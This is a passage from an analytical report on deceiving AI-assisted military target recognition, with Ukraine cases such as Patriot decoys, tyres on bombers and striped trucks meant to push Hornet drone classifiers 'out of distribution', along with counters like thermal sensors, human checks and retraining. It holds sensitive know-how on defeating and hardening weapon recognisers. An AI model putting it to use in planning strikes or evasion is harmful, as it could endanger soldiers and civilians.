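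A hypergame analysis should therefore describe what the owner believes about the recogniser, including which objects it can mistake for launchers and how often. Several people may share the role of owner and hold different beliefs, which a model with a single attacker leaves out. For example, an engineer may know that the software was never trained on plywood launchers, while the commander who sets the threshold takes a score of 0.9 to mean a 90 percent chance that the launcher is real.

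Researchers who apply hypergames to software agents mostly avoid the problem by giving the agents preferences. Most of the 49 studies that Trencsenyi and colleagues reviewed assume rational decision-makers with payoffs or perceived games built in, and only three specify how the agent works. Twenty-two are theoretical, 12 run experiments, and 15 test their systems in realistic simulations or similar settings, nine of them using simplified versions of the theory.

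Judging by their titles and the survey's categories, none of the 49 studies concerns target recognition. Cybersecurity is the most active field, and the others are robotics, communications, social simulation, multi-agent systems and general game theory. The closest studies deal with when to reveal sensors to an intruder, how a robot should search an area visually, how to protect a surveillance mission with cyber deception, and how a self-driving car should behave when road users cannot see one another. The last resembles camouflage, because one player may not know that another is there.

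The objection is weaker against software that learns by maximising a numerical reward, as some of the surveyed agents do. Modellers can treat that reward as a preference, but it may differ from the owner's. In the strike-or-look game, the attacker should strike when the chance that the launcher is real is above one half. If a wasted munition were worth −5 instead of −1, the chance would have to be above two-thirds. Software that engineers had rewarded only for correct labels would still call the object a launcher at 51 percent, and a weapon that struck on that label would do worse on average than one that looked, even if the software's estimate were exactly right.

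## What have field tests and the war in Ukraine shown?

The models make four testable predictions. Decoys should be worth using because they draw munitions, even when the enemy expects them. Fooling a recogniser should take few resources, but the trick should work less well once the enemy notices it. A second kind of sensor, or a person who checks the software, should recover much of what the deceived side has lost. Better surveillance should change how armies deceive without ending deception. The evidence broadly fits all four predictions, but most of it comes from simulations, single incidents and people with a stake in the findings.

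### Do decoys work on an enemy who expects them?

The most detailed figures come from a computer simulation that the U.S. Army ran at the end of the 1980s. According to Hémez's *To Survive, Deceive* (2021), the Army used a program called Janus to simulate two armoured companies, with 28 tanks in total, fighting a Soviet tank regiment. With decoys, the companies lost 18.3 percent fewer tanks and destroyed 4.5 percent more enemy tanks.

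The companies also became 28 percent better at detecting the enemy, whose reactions to the decoys revealed its position. The earlier example of one launcher and nine decoys included only wasted munitions, not this benefit. An enemy that knows some of the tanks are false may still reveal its position by firing at one.

In the simulation, decoys helped more in front of the real tanks than behind or among them. More than one decoy per tank brought no further gain, and four per tank could do harm by making the deception more obvious. In the launcher example, the recogniser accepted the same share of decoys however many there were. If a large number of decoys looks suspicious, that share falls as the number rises, and adding more eventually stops helping. But the simulated Soviet crews react as the programmers think real ones would, so the limit of one decoy per tank depends on the programmers'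 judgement.

Other American studies had similar results. Robitaille (2025), in a paper for Finabel, an organisation of European land force commanders, quotes a 1999 U.S. Army manual, which reports that several studies from the 1980s and 1990s found that camouflage, concealment and deception "greatly reduced correct target attacks", particularly when the plan included decoys. The quoted sentence gives no hit rates, distances or numbers of crews.

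Robitaille also describes a 1987 NATO exercise in which a decoy that imitated a vehicle to several kinds of sensor misled a helicopter pilot at a range of 200 metres and delayed the pilot in identifying the real threats. This one case shows that such a decoy can fool a person at close range, but not how often it will. The largest figure in Robitaille's paper is a claim by China's People's Liberation Army that decoys can raise the survivability of troops and equipment by up to 40 percent. The paper gives no method for that estimate.

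Ukraine offers a better test of whether decoys work on an enemy who expects them, since Russian forces have hunted its Patriot air defence batteries for more than three years. The Modern War Institute article on decoys, by two American officers assigned to the mission that supports Ukraine, compares Russian claims of destroyed Patriots with the number Ukraine received. By May 2025 Russian officials had claimed to have destroyed at least five Patriot systems, and they claimed as many as five more later that year. Ukraine had received only seven batteries by October 2025 and was still using Patriots to defend itself.

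The two officers take this as proof that the decoys work. Decoys probably explain some of the gap, but officials also exaggerate, and a claim to have destroyed a "system" may refer to a single launcher or radar. The article doesn't say how many decoys Russia has hit or how many munitions it has used on them.

The article opens with an account of one such strike in eastern Ukraine, which has no date or exact location and may be a composite. A Russian drone crew finds a launcher, a generator and a radar, attack drones destroy the radar, and state media celebrate. Bloggers then notice in the video that the interceptors look wooden, the generator is the wrong type, and a crew member is calmly driving a tow truck up to the wreck. The Russians in the account know about decoys but discover this one too late, after a real Patriot nearby has intercepted a missile. The officers argue that a decoy has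 served its purpose once it has delayed the enemy long enough for the real battery to fire or move.

Delay may be the main benefit of decoys when munitions are cheap. According to Hémez, a decoy tank that looks real to several kinds of sensor cost €30,000 to €150,000 ($36,000 to $180,000) in 2021. An American-made attack drone that Ukraine uses against Russian trucks costs a reported $6,000. Such a decoy costs as much as 6 to 30 of these drones, so it will usually lose money if the only benefit counted is the munitions it draws.

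Hémez cites an estimate of €15.9 million for a French Leclerc tank, so even the most expensive decoy pays for itself if it lowers the chance of losing the tank by one percentage point. Ukraine's Patriot crews keep the cost down by building decoys from painted wood, metal and parts of broken equipment.

Hémez adds that a poor decoy can be worse than none, because an enemy who detects the trick will search harder for the real target. The signaling models earlier in the report treat a failed decoy only as wasted.

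### Tyres on bombers

In August 2023 Russian ground crews began covering parked bombers with old tyres. A satellite photograph from 28 August shows a Tu-95MS at the Engels-2 air base with tyres on its wings and on top of its fuselage. According to Newdick (2026), in *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, the tyres were probably meant to confuse Ukrainian missiles and drones that find their targets by matching camera images against stored ones.

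Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of U.S. Central Command, gave this explanation some support in September 2024, when she said that "a lot of computer vision models" have difficulty identifying a plane with tyres on its wings. She was discussing AI models and data in general, and she did not report that any missile had missed. The Spanish news site Libertad Digital, in *Rusia resucita un truco de la I Guerra Mundial* (2026), nonetheless reported her remark as confirmation that the tyres had confused the software in Ukrainian cruise missiles.

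The tyre trick suits a parked bomber because the attacker is far away and may have nobody watching the missile's last seconds. The missile then resembles the weapon that acts on every label, so the deceiver only has to make it mislabel the plane. An attacker with a recent satellite photograph could give the missile a picture of the plane with tyres on top, but ground crews can rearrange the tyres in an afternoon.

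Russian forces have also tried the opposite trick, painting outlines of submarines and aircraft on their bases to lure missiles onto empty concrete, according to the broadcaster RFE/RL. A painted outline has no height and no engine heat, so it could only fool a weapon that identifies targets by their shape from above.

### The striped trucks

In spring 2026 Ukraine stepped up its attacks on Russian supply vehicles well behind the front. Strikes at these distances rose fourfold between February and May, according to *Тактика от 100 години*, the Bulgarian news site Vesti.bg's summary of a report in *The Telegraph*. The monitoring group Tochnyi located 130 strikes on Russian logistics vehicles in May.

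One of the main weapons is the Hornet, an American attack drone made of polystyrene. Its makers trained its software on thousands of hours of video of Russian equipment. RFE/RL describes a "choose-and-forget" attack, in which an operator selects an object, perhaps one the software has flagged, and the drone then dives on it by itself. One operator could therefore supervise several drones at once.

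In late May, photographs of Russian trucks painted in black and white stripes began to appear on social media. Russian bloggers said the paint was meant to confuse the Hornet. By 1 June, Newdick had found pictures of KamAZ and Ural heavy trucks with paint on almost everything, including the wheels.

The stripes resemble the "dazzle" paint that the British navy put on its ships from 1917. Bold shapes across the hull made it harder for a submarine officer to estimate a ship's course and speed through a periscope before firing a torpedo. The trucks' paint has a different purpose. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace and AI specialist at the University of Texas at Austin, told RFE/RL that it pushes the vehicles "out of distribution" for the drone's classifier. Geert De Cubber of Belgium's Royal Military Academy agreed that patterns missing from the drone's database would certainly affect its detector.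 He suggested that such software learns cues like dark green paint and the letter "Z", which Russian forces put on their vehicles.

Ukrainian analysts were less impressed, according to the news agency UNIAN. They said that dazzle paint worked against optical rangefinders, on large ships and at long distances, but makes practically no sense against machine vision. Their objection is sound if one expects the stripes to work as they did in 1917, but it doesn't address Humphreys's argument, which depends only on the paint being unfamiliar.

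But unfamiliar paint may have only a small effect. In the laboratory tests by Stein and colleagues, a covering that changed a vehicle's surface but left its outline clear lowered the detector's score much less than branches did, and stripes also leave a truck's outline clear. A Russian blogger also doubted that the paint would affect modern software, according to a France 24 report published by Modern Ghana, *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026).

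It is also unclear which stage of the attack the paint is meant to disrupt. The bloggers thought it was the Hornet's final dive, while Newdick thinks the paint is more likely meant to prevent detection during the software's search. By the time of the dive, the operator has already chosen the truck, and the software only has to track it. If the software tracks a distinctive patch of the image, bold stripes might make the truck easier to follow.

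### One truck, two receivers

A striped truck has two receivers, the software and any person who looks at the video. The stripes make the truck look unfamiliar to the software, but they also make it conspicuous to a person when it is on a dirt road. Newdick points out that the paint is therefore useful only where Ukrainians are unlikely to see the truck, even through a camera.

Whether the paint helps depends on how the attacker combines the software with a human viewer. In an invented example, the software flags 80 percent of plain trucks and 30 percent of striped ones. A person watching the video unaided notices 20 percent of plain trucks and 60 percent of striped ones, and recognises any truck the software points out.

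| How the attacker searches | Chance of finding a plain truck | Chance of finding a striped truck |
|---|---|---|
| The person looks only at what the software flags | 80 percent | 30 percent |
| The person also watches the video | 84 percent | 72 percent |

In the first arrangement, the paint works very well even though a person approves every strike, because that person never sees the trucks that the software misses. In the second arrangement, most of the benefit disappears. If the person noticed more than 77 percent of striped trucks, the paint would make those trucks easier to find than plain ones.

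Painted stripes should also help a truck in a convoy much less than one traveling alone, because the software needs to flag only one truck to draw a person's attention to the rest. If each of five striped trucks has a 30 percent chance of being flagged, and the chances are independent, the software flags at least one of them 83 percent of the time. The true figure is likely to be lower, since the same software is looking at similar paint and the chances are probably not independent.

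A spokesman for Brave1, the Ukrainian government's military technology programme, told RFE/RL that a human always authorises a strike and that AI "may help at certain parts of the process". But some experts have suggested that the Hornet can find and attack targets by itself. The Russian state newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta claims in *Бензовоз снял бой огневой группы с украинским дроном "Марсианин"* (2026) that it can work without a link to its operator.

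These statements can all be true. A person may authorise the strike before the drone loses its link, and the drone may be capable of more than Ukraine lets it do. The spokesman said who approves a target but not who or what finds it, so his statement is consistent with either row of the table.

### What a second sensor would add

Paint does little to hide the heat of an engine. SOFX's *Russia Revives WWI-Era Dazzle Camouflage on KamAZ Trucks* reports that the Ukrainian publication Defense Express thought a drone operator with a thermal camera might not even notice the stripes. Branka Marijan, a researcher at Project Ploughshares in Canada, told France 24 that Ukrainian drones reportedly use both ordinary and thermal cameras. If the drones detect trucks mainly with the thermal camera, the paint offers very little protection.

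Nick Reynolds, a land warfare specialist at the Royal United Services Institute in London, was more cautious. He said the result would depend on how the drone combines input from its cameras, and on whether the paint reduces the truck's heat signature or comes with thermal camouflage. Paint that fools only one camera would work if the drone's software needs both cameras to recognise the truck, but not if either one is enough.

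Thermal cameras also have weaknesses. *Camouflaging Vehicles Using Field Expedient Materials* describes a June 2001 test of how well improvised coverings hide vehicles at night. The testers used several thermal cameras, working in two infrared bands, at ranges of 1 to 9 kilometres in wooded mountains. The side facing the camera mattered, because an armoured vehicle such as the LAV-25 has its exhaust on the right and is considerably hotter there. A result from one side and one distance would therefore be of little use for predicting what a drone circling its target would detect. The weather was clear and dry throughout, so the test did not cover rain or fog.

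Gerwehr and Glenn list five ways to counter deception, and three of them apply easily to the trucks. A thermal camera changes the type of data, retraining the software changes the analysis, and a person watching the road adds another way to collect information. They hypothesize that combining methods works best, provided the receiver picks the right ones for the deception at hand, and the trucks would be a good case for testing this.

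### How long does a new pattern last?

Humphreys expects any one paint scheme to work only briefly. The engineers would have to retrain the classifier on thousands of images of striped vehicles, and the Russians could then change the pattern, forcing them to retrain it again. Infobae's *Cómo esconderse de los drones asesinos* (2026), a Spanish version of an article in *The Economist*, similarly argues that striped trucks will turn up in the training data once they are common enough.

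A new pattern may not last as long as Humphreys implies. Stein and colleagues made their training pictures with an image editor, and they needed only 14 examples to adapt it to an unfamiliar covering. Russian bloggers and Ukrainian channels published photographs of the striped trucks within days. If the same method works for paint, those photographs might have been enough to start retraining.

Repainting a truck costs very little, and nobody knows how well software can learn to ignore patterns in general. Newdick cites Moore's worry that programmers could spend a great deal of time on one pattern and gain almost nothing against the next.

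Russian crews were probably trying several paint designs at once, or painting whatever they liked, rather than changing patterns in response to Ukrainian software. RFE/RL noted that a truck with swirling black and white shapes had appeared after the first stripes and suggested that the designs might be evolving. But Newdick already had pictures of both designs on 1 June, three days after the post that Libertad Digital reproduces. That is too short a time for Ukraine to have retrained its software and for Russian crews to have responded.

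By July some Russian drones also had dazzle patterns, according to Infobae, presumably to make them harder for Ukrainian interceptor drones to identify. The spread of the patterns suggests that Russian units thought them worthwhile. A Brave1 spokesman acknowledged that the Russians were adapting but said that Ukraine was adapting faster, without giving details.

Retraining also increases the attacker's risk of targeting civilians, because the roads that Hornets patrol carry civilian traffic too. De Cubber said that software trained on military buses should not flag school buses. Marijan warned that aggressive training on one pattern might lead the software to flag a logo on a civilian vehicle or a design on a building.

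Suppose one truck in twenty on a road is military, and the software flags 80 percent of the military trucks and 2 percent of the civilian ones. About 68 percent of the flagged trucks are then military. If engineers broaden the software to catch striped trucks as well as plain ones, and it then flags 5 percent of the civilian trucks, the military share of flagged trucks falls to 46 percent. An operator who checks every flag has to reject more of them. If nobody checked, more civilians would be harmed because of the Russian army's paint.

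Newdick also raises the possibility that Ukraine could train its drones to hunt for the stripes. Nothing else on the battlefield looks like them, so the drones could treat any striped truck as hostile. In the signaling models, an appearance that only one type of sender uses reveals that sender's type. Russian crews could respond by painting a derelict truck and leaving it by the road as a decoy, and stripes would then no longer reliably identify a working truck.

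### What happened after the summer

Hornets were still attacking Russian convoys in late October. Rossiyskaya Gazeta described a video, filmed from a fuel truck, of a Hornet diving at the vehicle ahead, which carried a gun crew. The drone exploded before it hit anything, and the newspaper credited the gunners. *«Звезда» показала сбитый Hornet, ВСУ атакуют такими мирный транспорт*, a later report by the Russian defence ministry's television channel, Zvezda, shows a Hornet that a mobile team brought down with a machine gun, and neither outlet credits paint for the drones' failures.

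Both outlets would have reason to celebrate a cheap Russian trick that worked, so their silence is weak evidence that the paint did not work, though an army with a working countermeasure might prefer not to advertise it. Russia was protecting convoys with gun crews in October, which suggests that it did not trust paint alone to protect them.

### People who check, and people who are fooled

The human check has a mixed record in the field. It works when a person can use knowledge beyond the sensor data. In Kosovo, Serbian forces placed some decoys, including inflatable bridges, where there were no roads. Robitaille reports that this made them less credible. A recogniser that analysed only the bridge would have missed this clue.

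People do much worse when their images are no better than the software's. According to the Modern War Institute article, jamming and air defences have pushed both sides in Ukraine towards cheap reconnaissance drones with low-resolution video. Human analysts watching that video struggle to tell a medium-quality decoy from a Patriot. The bloggers who recognised the wooden interceptors had more time because they could study the strike video afterwards.

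A Chinese exercise suggests that errors in targeting software also mislead human commanders. Singer and Graham describe a night battle at Zhurihe, a training area in the Gobi Desert, between a Red force and a Blue force that used AI-assisted targeting. Blue believed it had destroyed Red's artillery. When Blue began moving its guns to avoid return fire, the exercise staff stopped the battle and announced that Blue had already lost more than half of its firing units.

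The Red commander said he had filled the range with decoy guns and "professional stand-ins", which imitated the signatures of units and troops. When Blue fired at these targets, it revealed the positions of its own guns, the same benefit that decoys brought in the Janus simulation. But this account comes from the winning commander, and it doesn't separate the decoys' effect on Blue's software from their effect on Blue's officers, who might have fired at the decoys without any AI.

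Singer and Graham report that *PLA Daily*, the Chinese military's newspaper, warned in April 2025 that China's own commanders could become dependent on technology and repeat the biases in its training data. The newspaper recommended adding deception to simulations and war games so that officers practise spotting and overruling bad advice from a machine. Later articles proposed that instructors record when an officer overrules a wrong algorithm and have the officer explain why.

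Some units have trained to see through decoys. In August 2023 a Chinese air force drone regiment added "real and fake targets" to its drills, and pilots had to tell them apart. A 2024 Chinese study deals with underwater drones that must recognise and ignore acoustic decoys when attacking a ship. These programmes show the Chinese military's priorities. A better measure of the training would be how often officers overrule the software when it is right, since distrusting all its labels protects an officer no better than trusting them all.

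### Deception under constant observation

The war in Ukraine has more cameras over its battlefields than any earlier war, so a Patriot decoy left parked and unattended no longer works. The Modern War Institute article describes crews who stay near the decoys, move the false radar and launchers around, and come out to tend them after a strike, which helps persuade the Russians that they hit something real. Real Patriot crews limit their own radio and radar emissions, so a silent decoy stands out less.

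Deception can also use sound. *The Future of Deception in War* (Ryan and Singer, 2025) describes a Ukrainian attack near the village of Lyptsi in December 2024. Drones dropped loudspeakers behind the Russian lines, which played recordings of Ukrainian voices to suggest soldiers who were not there. Dozens of armed ground robots then attacked elsewhere and took a trench without any Ukrainian soldier crossing the front line. It is hard to say how much the recordings contributed, since an all-robot assault would have surprised the defenders anyway.

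Hémez expects automation to create new targets for deception. Some armoured vehicles have active protection systems, which detect an incoming missile and react too fast for a crew to intervene. A decoy that imitates a laser rangefinder or a missile launch could set them off. If vehicles share alerts over a network, one false launch might turn the sensors and guns of a whole unit in the wrong direction. He also argues that an algorithm will accept a decoy that reproduces every signal it checks for, while a human operator might still have doubts. Hémez made these forecasts in 2021 and does not cite a trial of either.

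Chinese military writing extends the idea beyond the sensor to the systems behind it. According to Singer and Graham, an article in *PLA Daily* in May 2025 advised attacking an enemy's data, algorithms and computing power at the same time. Part of this would be deception, using coatings and emitters that make one vehicle resemble another or imitate its engine vibration. The attacks would also include floods of electromagnetic noise and strikes on data centres. Chinese companies already sell some of the equipment, including a full-size inflatable radar vehicle with parts that move by remote control.

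The evidence therefore supports the prediction that surveillance changes deception. There are far more cameras in Ukraine than before, but many of them produce poor images. A force with clear video from several angles might reject painted wooden decoys much more easily. The officers writing for the Modern War Institute expect jamming and limited analysis to cause similar problems in any war between major powers.

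### What the counts would need to include

Evidence on military deception has long been more anecdotal than experimental. Gerwehr and Glenn wrote in 2002 that the experimental work was often narrow and that the rest was informed opinion and anecdote. They noted that commanders had little analysis to help them decide even whether to use camouflage or decoys. Ryan and Singer found that only a handful of the tens of thousands of public reports on the lessons of Ukraine explored deception.

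The cases that become public are a biased sample, which makes decoys look more effective than they are and would make camouflage look less effective. Deceivers have reason to publicize a decoy that draws a missile, while one that the enemy ignores goes unreported. If a Hornet's software passes over a truck painted with stripes, nobody records the event, but a strike on such a truck produces a video that Ukraine may publish.

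Measuring the effect of the paint would require knowing how many striped and plain trucks were on the roads and how many of each the drones hit, and no one has published either figure. Suppose one truck in ten was striped in a month with 130 strikes. If the paint did nothing, about 13 strikes would hit striped trucks. If it halved the risk to each striped truck, about 7 would. Even if the paint did nothing, chance would produce a count that low in roughly one month out of twenty, so a confident estimate would require several months of data, and by then both the paint and the software would probably have changed. The comparison would also be biased if drivers with striped trucks felt safer and took more dangerous roads.
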